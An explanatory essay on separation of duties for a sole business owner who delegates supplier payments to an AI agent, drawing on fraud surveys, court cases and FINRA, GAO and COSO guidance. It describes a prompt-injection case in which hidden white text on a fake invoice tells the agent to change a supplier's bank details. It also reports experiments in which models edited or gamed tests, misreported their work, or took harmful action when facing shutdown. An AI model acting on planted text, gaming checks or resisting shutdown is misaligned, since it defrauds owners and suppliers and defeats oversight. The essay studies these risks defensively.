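# Separation of duties when one person both directs and checks an AI agent

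## What separation of duties is for, and what one owner with one agent lacks

Separation of duties, which many accountants call segregation of duties, divides a transaction among several people so that no one controls it from start to finish. It is part of internal control, the arrangements by which an organization guards its assets and keeps its books right. Governments, banks and companies apply it to supplier payments, payroll, stock and access to computer systems. Ferroni (2016), in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, gives the usual statement of the principle, that nobody should be in a position both to commit an error or fraud and to conceal it.

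Separation of duties needs more than one person, so an owner without staff could never use it. But that owner did all the work and saw every payment go out. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying bills or changing files, without an instruction for each step. When the owner hands the work to an agent, the owner becomes its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and alone gives the instructions, grants the access and checks the result. The agent now makes payments that the owner has not looked at, and there is no colleague to look instead.

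### The four duties and one invoice

Writers on internal control count the duties differently. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, lists three: authority, custody and accounting. The model that Ferroni describes as the most widely adopted adds a fourth, verification. The Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments, lists the same four under slightly different names, which are the clearest.

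Authorization is deciding that a transaction should happen. Custody is holding the asset or the access to it. The University of North Texas' *Procedures for Segregation of Duties* counts control over data, stock or cash as custody, so by that definition, holding the password to a bank account is custody, just like holding the key to a cash box. Recording is keeping the books. Reconciliation is comparing the books with evidence from outside them, such as a bank statement.

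For example, a joinery with four people might receive an invoice for $4,800 from its timber supplier. The manager checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note, then approves it. The bookkeeper enters it in the ledger as a debt to the supplier. The clerk, who alone can log in to the bank account, sends $4,800 to the account number on file, and the bookkeeper marks the debt as paid. At the end of the month, the estimator, who can neither send money nor edit the ledger, gets the statement straight from the bank and compares it with the ledger line by line. The bookkeeper can change the supplier's account number on file only after the manager has approved the change.

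Large organizations divide the work more finely. The Washington State Auditor's diagram of a supplier payment has ten roles, including one for recording that the goods arrived and another for printing and mailing the checks. The handbook also describes what one person could do with two of these roles. Someone who processes payments and can also add suppliers could invent a supplier, or redirect a real supplier's money to a private account. Someone who processes payments and also reconciles the bank account could make an improper payment and then hide it. Some combinations are less harmful than others. Ferroni accepts, for reasons of cost, one person handling both custody and recording, as long as someone independent authorizes or verifies the transactions.

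### An accomplice and a second look

The division of duties has two purposes, and the first is to make theft harder. If the clerk sends the $4,800 to a private account, the bank statement shows a payee that the ledger does not, and the estimator will find it. To get away with it, the clerk has to ask the estimator for help, and the estimator may refuse or tell the manager. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* bases the whole control on the premise that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. GAO concedes that separation still cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because employees can act together.

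Separation of duties is also meant to catch honest mistakes, without anyone having to suspect anyone else. If the supplier bills for sixty boards and delivers fifty, the manager can spot the shortfall from the delivery note. If the clerk types $8,400 instead of $4,800, the estimator can spot the error on the bank statement. Each of them works from a different document, so an error that looks fine on one can stand out on another.

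People often confuse separation of duties with four-eyes review, which requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect. The Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* requires that person to be independent and competent. Four-eyes review puts two people on the same step, while separation of duties puts different people on different steps. The US government's catalog of security controls treats the two separately. Its dual authorization entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two people to approve a single command. Its separation of duties entry, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, covers dividing functions among individuals or roles. Other sources distinguish them less strictly. The corporate treasurers' *Four eyes*, on ACT Wiki, treats four-eyes review as one example of segregation of duties. The Massachusetts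 Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* tells short-staffed departments that review by one other person is enough if the review is recorded.

The looser usage can be expensive. The Journal of Accountancy's *Do you really know where the money’s going?* (2017) describes a real case at a small film company it calls MediaCo. Jenny ran the finances, and one of the two founders, Kevin or Ivan, had to approve the payments she entered. Kevin checked them against the invoices, but Ivan did not. From time to time Jenny replaced a supplier's bank details with her sister's and sent the payment to Ivan. A couple of weeks later, when Ivan was out of the office, she submitted the same invoice to Kevin with the right details so that the supplier got paid. She alone kept the accounts, and she spread the extra cost over several expense lines. She took about $75,000 in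 three years. The theft was discovered only because she fell ill and an unpaid supplier called the assistant covering for her.

At MediaCo, a second person checked payments when they were made, but nobody except Jenny handled the ledger, where she hid the theft.

### The same invoice with one owner and one agent

Now suppose the joinery has one owner and no staff. The owner connects an agent to the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices when they fall due. When the timber invoice arrives by email, the agent matches it with the order, enters it in the ledger and pays it. At the end of the month, the agent compares the ledger with the bank's records and reports that they agree.

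| Duty | Joinery with four people | One owner with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The manager approves the invoice | The owner gives one standing instruction; the agent applies it to each invoice |
| Custody | The clerk sends the money | The agent sends it, with access that the owner granted and also holds |
| Recording | The bookkeeper keeps the ledger | The agent keeps the ledger |
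| Reconciliation | The estimator compares the ledger with the bank statement | The agent makes the comparison; the owner reads its summary, or doesn't |

The agent combines custody and recording with most of reconciliation and the day-to-day part of authorization. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* forbids any one employee to issue the order, match the delivery, match the invoice and authorize the payment, but an agent with this much access can do all four. The remaining duties all fall to the owner, who gives the agent its standing instruction, grants its access and has the final say on whether the result is right.

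A better arrangement on paper would give the agent custody and recording and leave authorization and reconciliation to the owner. This is much like the merger that Ferroni tolerates, and Ferroni notes that organizations often give those last two duties to the same authority. But an owner gets an agent in order to stop looking at every invoice, so the agent tends to end up handling approvals too. When the owner does look, it is usually at something the agent prepared. The owner counts as a second person only to the extent that the owner sees evidence that did not pass through the agent.

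No one oversees the owner either. According to GAO, separation of duties reduces management override, in which a manager bypasses the controls that apply to everyone else. A sole owner can lift any limit they have set, at any time and for any reason.

Using more agents does not by itself fix this. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), who work at the consultancy PwC, argue that companies built their controls on the assumption that humans perform the actions, systems enforce the rules and auditors review the logs. They describe a technology company whose agents handled sales, revenue entries, purchasing and commissions on four separate platforms. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned.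 Each step was within the rules, but no person had looked at the whole chain. They do not name the company, and the story reads more like an illustration than a documented case, but the mechanism is plausible. An owner who replaced one agent with four, each handling one duty, would have the same gap unless somebody traced the timber invoice from the order to the bank statement.

The standard advice for organizations too small to divide the work is to use a compensating control, a different check that replaces the missing separation. GAO, Missouri and Washington all provide for this. But much of what they suggest is more supervision or auditing, which also requires another person.

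### The risks that remain

The control also serves a different purpose in a one-person business. Its classic target is embezzlement, which is taking property that belongs to someone else and that the taker holds in trust. If the business is unincorporated, the owner cannot embezzle its money because it is already the owner's. A company, however, is a separate legal person, and English courts have held that people who wholly own and run one can still steal from it, which mostly harms its creditors. Other risks remain, some to the owner and some to other people.

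The most obvious risk is agent error, such as paying an invoice twice, reading $4,800 as $48,000, or mistaking a quotation for a bill. A human clerk makes the same mistakes, but an agent can repeat one across every invoice in the mailbox before anyone checks the ledger.

An agent can also misreport its work, even without a motive. It may report that it has reconciled the account when it compared only part of the statement, or when the comparison failed and it filled the gap with a plausible figure. This affects the owner much as concealment by a bookkeeper would, because the report that should reveal the problem is itself wrong.

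Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Suppose a fraudster sends the joinery an invoice in the timber supplier's name and adds, in white type on the white page, that the supplier has changed banks and that the reader should update the account number and pay at once. The owner sees an ordinary invoice when opening the file, but the agent may act on the hidden text.

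People fall for this too. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office's *Segregation of duties* lists spoofing, in which a message from a stranger looks like one from a trusted sender, among the risks that grow when one employee holds several functions. In the four-person joinery, a clerk fooled by such a message still cannot change the account number. The owner's agent can change the number, send the money and then reconcile the payment against the record it altered, so the two will match. The owner may not learn of the problem until a supplier calls to ask for his money, which is how Jenny was exposed.

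Someone who steals the owner's password can both give the agent new instructions and approve whatever it asks to do. The thief needs no accomplice, because the owner's account is the only one that can be used to reject the agent's requests.

Owners can also miss their own mistakes. An owner who misremembers the agreed price of the timber will write the wrong price into the agent's instructions, and will find nothing odd when the agent pays exactly that amount.

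The last risk is to people other than the owner. An owner can bill customers for work not done, show a lender inflated sales or leave income off a tax return, and an agent may prepare the paperwork. In the four-person firm, the bookkeeper would at least have known, and could have refused or reported it. Controls that the owner chooses and can switch off do little to prevent this harm, and the people with an interest in stopping it are outside the business.

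### How much a second check is worth

For most of these risks the natural remedy is to have somebody, or something, check the work again. How much that helps depends on one quantity that is easy to overlook:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the joinery receives 1,000 faulty invoices and the first check misses 20% of them, or 200. If the second check also misses 20% of those 200, 40 get through, which is 4% of the original 1,000. If it misses 60%, 120 get through, or 12%. If it misses 100%, the second check contributes nothing and all 200 get through.

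The reviewer in the 12% case may be just as accurate as the one in the 4% case. Suppose the reviewer misses 120 of the 200 faulty invoices that the first check missed, and 80 of the 800 that it caught. That is 200 misses in 1,000, the same 20% as before. Testing the two checks separately would show a 20% miss rate for each in both cases. The difference appears only when both checks examine the same invoices and someone counts the faulty ones that both missed.

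Independence here is the degree to which a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of whoever is under review. Reviewers who lack it have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. This happens when both read the same document, both hold the same false belief, or the second relaxes because the first has already approved. Two AI models can have correlated errors, just as two people can. An owner who reads only the agent's summary has little independence, because the summary leaves out whatever the agent overlooked. An owner who also has the bank statement does far better, and might catch more than 80% of what the agent missed, because the statement shows things that the invoice and the ledger do not.

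Auditors also use "independent" in an older sense. The Washington State Auditor calls an employee independent if they have no access to the cash and can therefore report a missing deposit without being implicated in the theft. An owner checking an agent is independent in this sense for most errors, because the owner has no theft to cover up. But the owner falls short of independence in the statistical sense, especially when the fault was in the owner's instructions.

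The formula also overstates how well any pair of checks works against an adversary. Average miss rates suit accidental errors, which reach strong and weak reviewers alike, but Jenny chose which founder saw her altered payments. If Kevin would have caught all of them and Ivan none, the founders' average miss rate was 50%, but the actual rate was 100% because she sent them to Ivan. Similarly, someone who plants instructions in an invoice can reword them until a version gets past both the agent and whatever checks it, and the relevant miss rate is then the one for that version.

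## What fraud in small businesses shows about one person holding every duty

Many small businesses already give one employee the job that the joinery's owner gives to an agent. A bookkeeper pays the suppliers, keeps the ledger and reconciles the bank account, and the owner sees whatever the bookkeeper prepares. Investigators and courts have recorded many cases of fraud under this arrangement. These cases are the closest available evidence of what an owner risks by handing over every duty at once, although a bookkeeper differs from an agent in some important ways.

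### The 2026 fraud study

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, is probably the largest collection of cases. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its certified examiners to each describe the largest occupational fraud, meaning fraud that someone commits against the organization they work for, that they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

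About 22% of the cases came from organizations with fewer than 100 employees. Their median loss was $126,000, compared with $123,000 in organizations with 10,000 or more employees, and the medians for the two groups in between were slightly lower. Half of the small firms' losses fell between $30,000 and $500,000. A firm of ten people may not survive a $126,000 loss that a large company can absorb.

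Small firms do not always lose the most to fraud. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), ACFE's 2018 edition put the median loss at $200,000 for firms with fewer than 100 employees and $104,000 for all others, while the 2016 edition put it at $150,000 for both small and large businesses. Because the gap changes so much between editions, the safest conclusion is that a fraud tends to cost small firms about as many dollars as it costs very large ones.

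### Schemes that need more than one duty

Some kinds of fraud are much more common in cases from small firms. Billing fraud, in which an employee gets the organization to pay a false or inflated invoice, appeared in 28% of cases from firms with fewer than 100 employees and 18% of cases from larger ones. Check and payment tampering (forging or redirecting a payment) appeared in 18% of the small firms' cases and 8% of the larger firms' cases. Skimming (taking money before anyone records it) appeared in 17% and 6%, respectively.

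Each of these frauds is hard to commit for someone who holds only one duty. To bill the joinery for timber that never came, a bookkeeper has to add a false supplier to the ledger and get the invoice approved, and a manager who asks for the delivery note will stop it. A clerk who redirects a payment must also control the reconciliation, or whoever checks the ledger against the bank statement will find it. Claims Journal (2008), reporting on an earlier edition of the study, noted that check tampering commonly occurs where nobody has separated payment duties. An employee who pockets a customer's $900 deposit must also be able to edit that customer's account, or the joinery will send a reminder and the customer will complain.

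Corruption, such as taking bribes from a supplier, and theft of assets other than cash were no more common in small firms than in large ones. More than half of the cases of each involved several perpetrators. This fits the idea that small firms are especially exposed to frauds that one person can carry out alone by holding several duties. The percentages are shares of reported cases, so they don't measure how often any of these frauds happens in the average small firm.

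The joinery's agent has all the access the first two schemes require. It can't pocket cash, but a fraudster who got it to print a different account number on the joinery's own invoices would divert customers' money before it reached the ledger, much as skimming does.

### Three checks an owner could copy

ACFE also asked which of 18 anti-fraud controls each organization had when the fraud took place. An owner could do a version of three of them without help. In management review, someone in charge looks over the accounts and transactions. Data monitoring means searching the transactions for anything odd, such as two payments for the same invoice. A surprise audit is an unannounced check.

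| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without | Small firms that had it | Larger firms that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 and 18 | 41% | 79% |
| Data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 and 16 | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 | 16% | 52% |

The figures in the table are associations that ACFE did not adjust for other differences between the organizations, so they don't show that a surprise audit will halve an owner's losses. For example, organizations with a code of conduct lost a median of $100,000, against $200,000 for those without one, but a written code can hardly halve a theft by itself. More likely, firms that write one also do many other things well, and the same is probably true of firms that hold surprise audits. All 18 controls were associated with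 lower losses, as one would expect if each were partly a sign of a well-run organization.

Hindsight may also widen the gap. An examiner who has just uncovered a large, years-long theft may be more likely to say that nobody was reviewing the accounts. Firm size explains less of the gap than one might expect. Small firms use every control less, but median losses differed by only $26,000 between the size groups, compared with $102,000 between firms with and without management review.

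ACFE asked examiners for their largest case, which pushes the losses up, because the largest of 20 cases is in the top 5%. In this survey, 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in two years. Kennedy (2018), in *Asset misappropriation in small businesses*, noted that research of this kind may also miss the small businesses that cannot afford a fraud examiner or don't want one. In the 2026 survey, 59% of the examiners worked in-house for a single organization, and few small firms employ a fraud examiner. A business counted as "small" here can have 90 people, and one with an owner and no staff would rarely appear at all.

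David Fordham of James Madison University visited 56 randomly selected businesses with 3 to 35 employees and offered each a free review of its accounting controls, according to JMU's *Dr. David Fordham Exposes Fraud in Small Businesses* (2013). He found fraud in 17 of them, or 30%, and suspected it in five more whose records were too poor to tell. The 30% is a rough guide, since owners who accept a free review may differ from those who refuse. But it suggests that fraud in small firms is common enough for an owner to worry about. ACFE's cases can't show how common fraud is, because all of them are frauds.

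I would give the most weight to the duration column. Dividing the median loss by the median number of months gives about $9,300 a month both with and without surprise audits. This crude calculation suggests that thefts in organizations with surprise audits ran at about the same rate but ended sooner. Across the whole study, frauds caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. A check that finds a problem earlier should reduce the loss, whether a person or an AI agent caused it.

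The eight-month figure does not transfer to an agent. A dishonest bookkeeper takes money slowly to avoid attention, while an agent with a wrong account number could send out a month's payments in an afternoon. The most an owner can lose before someone notices is the rate of loss multiplied by the time until detection. Because an agent could lose money much faster, the owner would need to check far more often than every eight months or limit how fast the agent can send money.

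### Trust in one bookkeeper

Trust is the usual explanation for why so few small firms review their employees' work, even though review costs little. Kramer (2015), in *Trust, but verify*, urged owners to learn how internal fraud works and warned them not to rely on an external audit to find it. *Financial C.R.I.M.Es in small businesses*, which examined court cases, found that managers had placed "immense trust" in the employees who stole from them and had not vetted them before hiring. The thefts lasted between 1 and 12.5 years.

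This trust is understandable. *Fraud in Small Businesses* (Bunn, Ethridge and Crow, 2019) describes owners who are good at their trade but weak at accounting, and who hire someone to handle the money so they can get back to the work they enjoy. These owners then have trouble judging whether the books are right. Owners of small firms are likely to hand work to an AI agent for much the same reasons, and to have the same trouble judging the result.

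Bunn and colleagues also surveyed owners and managers in Texas, sending out 300 questionnaires and getting 20 usable replies. Of the 20 firms, 19 considered internal controls necessary, and 17 rated trust and family feeling at 8 or more out of 10. Thirteen reconciled their bank accounts, but only one of them had someone other than the preparer check the reconciliation. The link between trust and neglect was less clear than Bunn and colleagues had expected, since only 8 of the 17 trusting firms reported little oversight of employees. Twenty firms are too few to settle the question, and a shortage of time or accounting knowledge could explain the missing checks just as well.

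Court records show in more detail what happens when nobody checks an employee's work. *In employees we Trust* (Othman and Ameer, 2022) examines 18 New Zealand cases from 2006 to 2020 in which employees used computer access to steal from small businesses. The average loss was about NZ$190,000, and five of the businesses closed.

Othman and Ameer describe an employee, whom they call Matthew, who stole about NZ$74,000 from a 20-year-old firm over six years. The owner thought him a perfectionist and trusted him completely. Matthew worked long hours and would not take time off even for his honeymoon, although he had paid leave for it. He could both run the payroll and add suppliers to the system. He raised his own wages five times. Four times he entered a commission for a salesperson and changed the bank account to his own. He also created false suppliers whose payments went to his account. An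 auditor finally noticed irregularities, and the payments led back to Matthew's bank accounts.

In another case, an employee called Pamela needed the owner's approval for each list of payments, which is a form of four-eyes review. The owner signed the lists without checking them, and so approved 76 payments, totalling NZ$203,508, to suppliers that did not exist. The payments averaged about NZ$2,700, small enough to look routine. Othman and Ameer point out that he could have compared the lists with delivery records or with the company's approved suppliers. An owner who approves an agent's payments from the agent's own summary has not checked them either, even if the agent is honest.

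ACFE's data do not support treating an employee's first five years as safe. About 55% of the perpetrators in its sample had been with the organization for five years or less, though those who had stayed longer took more. Fordham, with a smaller sample, found no improprieties where the accountant had been there for five years or less, and suggested that honest bookkeepers gradually give in to temptation once they realize that nobody is watching. An agent can do harm from the day the owner connects it, because it has full access from the start. Over time, the change is mainly in the owner, who checks less after each month without a visible problem.

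### Which lessons carry over to an agent

Auditors often explain employee fraud with the fraud triangle, which goes back to criminologist Donald Cressey's 1953 work on embezzlers. Its three parts are a pressure such as gambling debts, an opportunity to take the money, and a way for the thief to justify the act. An agent has no debts or lifestyle to keep up, but it has plenty of opportunity, so controls on opportunity should carry over to agents much better than controls on motive.

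There is some experimental support for this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave ten AI models simulated office jobs in 35 scenarios. While working through its tasks, the agent came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or take away its tools, and an opening to do something harmful in response. The experimenters then removed the threat, the opening, or both. A simple average over the ten models gives these rates of harmful action:

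| What the agent came across | Average rate of harmful action |
|---|---|
| Threat and opening | 24% |
| Opening only | 17% |
| Threat only | 8% |
| Neither | 0.5% |

On average, removing the opening cut harm by about two-thirds, while removing the threat cut it by less than a third, but models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did harm in about 35% of runs with either the opening or the threat alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost none under any condition. The scenarios were also invented, and an AI model graded the answers. Still, an owner can reduce openings but has little idea what a given model will treat as a threat.

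Controls on opportunity also work against mistakes and planted instructions, as well as bad intentions. One of the New Zealand employees, Bethany, replaced suppliers' account numbers with those of her partner and her son, and took about NZ$147,000. Othman and Ameer recommend that only the owner should be able to change such details. An agent under the same restriction could not change the timber supplier's account number, even if it followed instructions written in white text on an invoice.

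The table below sorts the common controls in this way.

| Control | How it works on an employee | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner can change suppliers' bank details | Removes an opportunity | Carries over |
| Owner reads the bank statement | Finds wrong payments | Carries over, if the agent cannot alter the statement |
| Data monitoring | Finds unusual payments | Carries over |
| Surprise audit | Finds theft early and frightens the thief | The finding carries over; the fright mostly doesn't |
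| Compulsory vacation | Lets a stand-in see the books | Works only if the owner arranges a stand-in |
| Background check | Screens out people with a record | Carries over in part, as a choice between models |
| Watching for debts or lavish spending | Reveals a motive | Does not carry over |
| Threat of dismissal or prosecution | Deters | Mostly does not carry over |

The entry on compulsory vacations is based on the court cases, where, according to Othman and Ameer, nearly half of the frauds came to light when the employee was away or had left the business. An AI agent has no such absences, so an owner who wants the same benefit has to switch it off for a few days and do the work by hand.

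#### Fear of being caught

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether the prospect of an audit restrains an agent. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. An agent was counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote its program to satisfy the faulty one. In half of the 600 runs, the instructions also said that a human auditor would review every file change.

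Cheating was somewhat less common with the warning, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction that Ozer and Nti had registered in advance. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the warning and 75% with it. The warning barely changed how often DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated, and two Claude models never cheated. Of two models that Ozer and Nti added later, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the warning and 26 with it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run under both conditions. A threat of shutdown, the closest equivalent of dismissal, made no difference among the three original models that cheated. An owner loses nothing by telling an agent that someone will check its work, but should not rely on the warning to prevent cheating.

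A plain instruction worked far better. In a follow-up with all seven models, Ozer and Nti told the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and that it should leave the test failing and report the conflict. None of the 280 runs involved cheating. The equivalent for the joinery would be to tell the agent to leave an invoice unpaid if it doesn't match the order, and to report the mismatch. Small programming tasks are very different from paying suppliers, and a clear instruction may not stop an agent from following a planted one, but adding it takes only a sentence. The result also shows that some of what looks like a bad motive in an agent may be confusion about which of two goals comes first.

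#### Vetting and warning signs

Background checks are a weak control on people. ACFE found that 88% of perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge. Vetting may work better for agents, because anyone can run the same model through the same task many times, and the differences between models are large. Asking a model how it would behave doesn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming runs. Test results from tasks like the owner's are more reliable than a model's account of its principles, but they may not hold for the model's next version.

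Most of the warning signs of fraud disappear when an AI agent does the work. In ACFE's study, 84% of perpetrators showed at least one sign, most often living beyond their means (39%), which an agent doesn't do. The agent's reports to the user are a poor replacement for these signs. In Ozer and Nti's 467 cheating runs, including those of the added models, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning 97% of the time but explained it clearly in its report only 30% of the time.

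Some motive for fraud remains in the business. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025) argues that with AI, the pressure behind fraud lies with the organization that sets up the system. In a one-person business that means the owner, and limiting the agent's access to the bank does not restrain an owner who is short of cash.

### Who is left to report a problem

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, more than any kind of audit and nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of those tips, customers 21%, suppliers 11%, and banks or other financial institutions 3%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and tips from customers and suppliers at most 14%. A sole owner has no employees and so lacks the largest source of tips.

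Small firms may benefit less from tips. In ACFE's 2026 cases, only 24% of them had a hotline for reporting fraud, compared with 85% of the larger organizations.

Customers and suppliers can still report problems, but an agent can keep those reports from the owner. If the timber supplier emails to ask why nobody has paid him, the message arrives in the mailbox the agent manages. The agent may look in the ledger, see the debt marked as paid, and politely tell him so, without the owner ever hearing about it. A phone number or email address that the agent can't access would solve this, as long as suppliers and customers know about it.

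The owner also has to follow up when suppliers complain. In the New Zealand cases, suppliers complained that they had not received their money, but the owners did not check whether anyone had paid the invoices, or into which account. An owner should check the bank's own record, which shows the account number the money went to.

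## How regulators and auditors treat people who supervise themselves

A stockbroker who works alone has no colleague to check their advice, and a lawyer in solo practice may be the only person who looks at the account holding clients' money. Regulators have had to decide what such people must do instead of dividing their duties. Most of their rules are older than AI agents. Some regulators let people review their own work if they keep a written record, and others ask for different checks. Where the risk falls mainly on clients or the public, regulators often require an outsider to do the checking.

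### An exemption for the one-person firm

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that licenses and disciplines US stockbroking firms, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep its staff within the law. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires the firm's procedures to prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities. The procedures must also prohibit supervisors from reporting to, or having their pay set by, someone they supervise, because supervisors are unlikely to be strict with someone who can fire them.

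FINRA exempts firms that cannot follow these prohibitions because the firm is too small or its supervisor is too senior. It expects the exemption to apply mainly to sole proprietors and to top executives with nobody above them. A firm that uses the exemption must document the factors that led it to conclude that it cannot comply, and how its arrangement still meets the general duty to supervise.

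A sole proprietor can list the factors in one line, because there is nobody else to do the supervising, but explaining the arrangement takes more work. A broker might write, for example, that every Friday they compare the week's sales with a checklist and keep the marked copies. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which explained the rule before it took effect, says that a firm need not tell FINRA it is using the exemption. Nobody has to approve the arrangement in advance, so the first outsider to see the document may be an examiner who asks for it.

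The other supervisory duties still apply. Whoever reviews the firm's correspondence must record which message they reviewed, when, and what they did about any significant problem. FINRA warns that opening a message does not by itself count as reviewing it. A supervisor may use software to select transactions for review, but must check the software's settings and is responsible if they are badly chosen. By the same reasoning, if the joinery's owner told an agent to flag only invoices above $5,000 and a false one for $4,800 got through, the owner would be responsible.

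FINRA's ban on self-supervision applies to one-person supervisory offices of larger firms, so working alone in an office does not by itself qualify someone for an exception. FINRA reminds these firms to review such offices with particular care.

### The Logan Group case

Kevin Logan ran a one-man firm, The Logan Group Securities. In March 2021, FINRA censured the firm and fined it $15,000 over its procedures for selling variable annuities, which are retirement investments whose value depends on the funds inside them. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings (FINRA, 2021).

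The same annuity can come in several share classes. With B shares, the customer typically pays a charge for withdrawing money in the first seven years. L shares shorten that period to three or four years but have higher annual fees. A teacher who will not withdraw the money for 20 years would pay those fees for flexibility they may never use, so a supervisor has good reason to ask why the seller recommended L shares.

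*FINRA fines investment firm US$15,000 over variable annuities* (Hamblin, 2021) reports that the firm sold mainly to educators. In the year to September 2018, 19 customers bought 24 L-share contracts for about $2.8 million, and the firm had no written procedure for recommending one share class over another. In 2016 the firm had told FINRA that it would give each customer a document listing the expenses of the different types of annuity and ask the customer to initial it. FINRA found that the firm had not done this in any of the 25 sales in question.

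A lawyer writing on JD Supra called FINRA's reasoning a Möbius strip. Logan was the firm's only licensed person, so FINRA was faulting him for writing procedures that would not have helped him notice problems with his own recommendations. FINRA never found any of the recommendations unsuitable. The lawyer asked why FINRA had not charged Logan with making unsuitable recommendations if it disliked his choice of share class.

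The lawyer also assumed that FINRA's rules never allow anyone to supervise themselves, which overlooks the exemption. But the main criticism does not depend on that assumption. Someone who sincerely thinks L shares are right for a customer when making the sale will probably still think so when reviewing it a few days later.

A written procedure gives an outsider something to test. An examiner can open the file and see whether a teacher initialed the list of expenses. Judging whether L shares suited that teacher is harder, because the examiner would have to know the teacher's savings and plans, and might still disagree with Logan in good faith. The procedure would also have brought in a second person, the customer, who would have seen the costs before buying.

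This reply is a better argument for the written procedure than for self-review, because documentation lets someone else inspect a self-review but does not make the review more accurate. Logan's self-supervision did not correct the missing documents. FINRA found the problem on a visit in 2018, about two years after the firm made its promise. An examiner who checks only for initials could also pass a broker who collects all of them but sells bad annuities.

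### Firms that have other reviewers

FINRA is less tolerant when a firm has other people who could do the checking. In April 2026, it fined MCAP, a New York trading firm, $125,000 (FINRA, 2026). MCAP's procedures did not specify who should review the electronic messages of certain licensed supervisors, and the firm let some of them review their own. FINRA concluded that MCAP had therefore failed to reasonably review thousands of messages over about seven years. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $125k fine on MCAP* reports that the firm had about 50 licensed people and three branches. With that many people, MCAP would have struggled to argue that nobody else could review the messages.

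The fine also covered other failures, so it does not show what FINRA charges for self-review alone. In one, the former head of a business line used a colleague's user ID and password to file forms with FINRA, so more than 75 forms appeared to be the colleague's responsibility. An agent that uses its owner's login creates the same problem, because the bank's records will show that the owner paid the timber supplier even if the agent did.

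A separate reviewer does not guarantee a real review. At Great Point Capital, also in FINRA's June 2026 list, one representative sent retail customers more than a thousand emails containing misleading or exaggerated statements, and supervisory staff marked them all "compliant". J.P. Morgan Securities accepted a $3.25 million fine partly because it had not reasonably acted on thousands of alerts about one representative's customers. It has since paid more than $55 million to customers who complained. A sole owner who reads the bank statement every week may be supervising better than these firms' compliance departments did.

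### Compensating controls

Outside stockbroking, organizations with too few staff to separate duties usually use a compensating control instead. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, lets managers choose the control, but its general advice gives an order of preference.

A preventive control stops a wrong payment before it happens, and a detective control finds it afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it is generally more cost-efficient. If they cannot prevent a problem, they should make detection stronger and faster. For example, if the joinery's bank cannot restrict the agent to suppliers already on file, the owner should look at the account every day instead of every month.

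GAO also says that checking individual items is generally more precise than checking totals, and that a routine check is more precise than an occasional one. A monthly total of $61,000 paid to suppliers may look normal even if it includes a false invoice for $4,800.

According to GAO, automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less susceptible to human error. This reasoning fits a payment limit at the bank, which applies the same rule every time. It is weaker support for having an AI agent judge whether an invoice looks genuine, because the agent makes its own errors.

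COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies whose framework for internal control many companies use, gives more specific advice. It suggests four controls for managers of small organizations that cannot fully separate duties:

| COSO's suggestion | What the joinery's owner could do |
|---|---|
| Regularly review reports of detailed transactions | Read the bank's own list of payments |
| Check selected transactions against their documents | Pick five payments and find the order and delivery note for each |
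| Periodically count physical assets | Count the timber and compare it with the stock records |
| Check reconciliations, or do them independently | Compare one month's ledger with the bank statement by hand |

All four are possible without hiring anyone. COSO wrote them for managers with employees, and they were less useful to an owner who did every job, because that owner would only have been rechecking their own work. An owner with an agent has work to check that they did not do themselves, so in this respect the standard advice fits them better than it fits an owner who does every job.

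COSO stresses that separation of duties "is not an end in itself" but a way to reduce a risk. Managers should therefore ask whether other controls address the same risk, and whether people apply them conscientiously enough. A sole owner can answer the first question by working through the possible losses. The second is harder to answer, because nobody else will notice if the owner starts rushing the Friday check.

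One of COSO's reassurances does not apply well to AI agents. COSO notes that small organizations often buy software that only the developer changes, and that their staff generally lack the skill to make unauthorized modifications. An agent that can write code may have that skill, so its access to the accounting software matters more than a bookkeeper's would.

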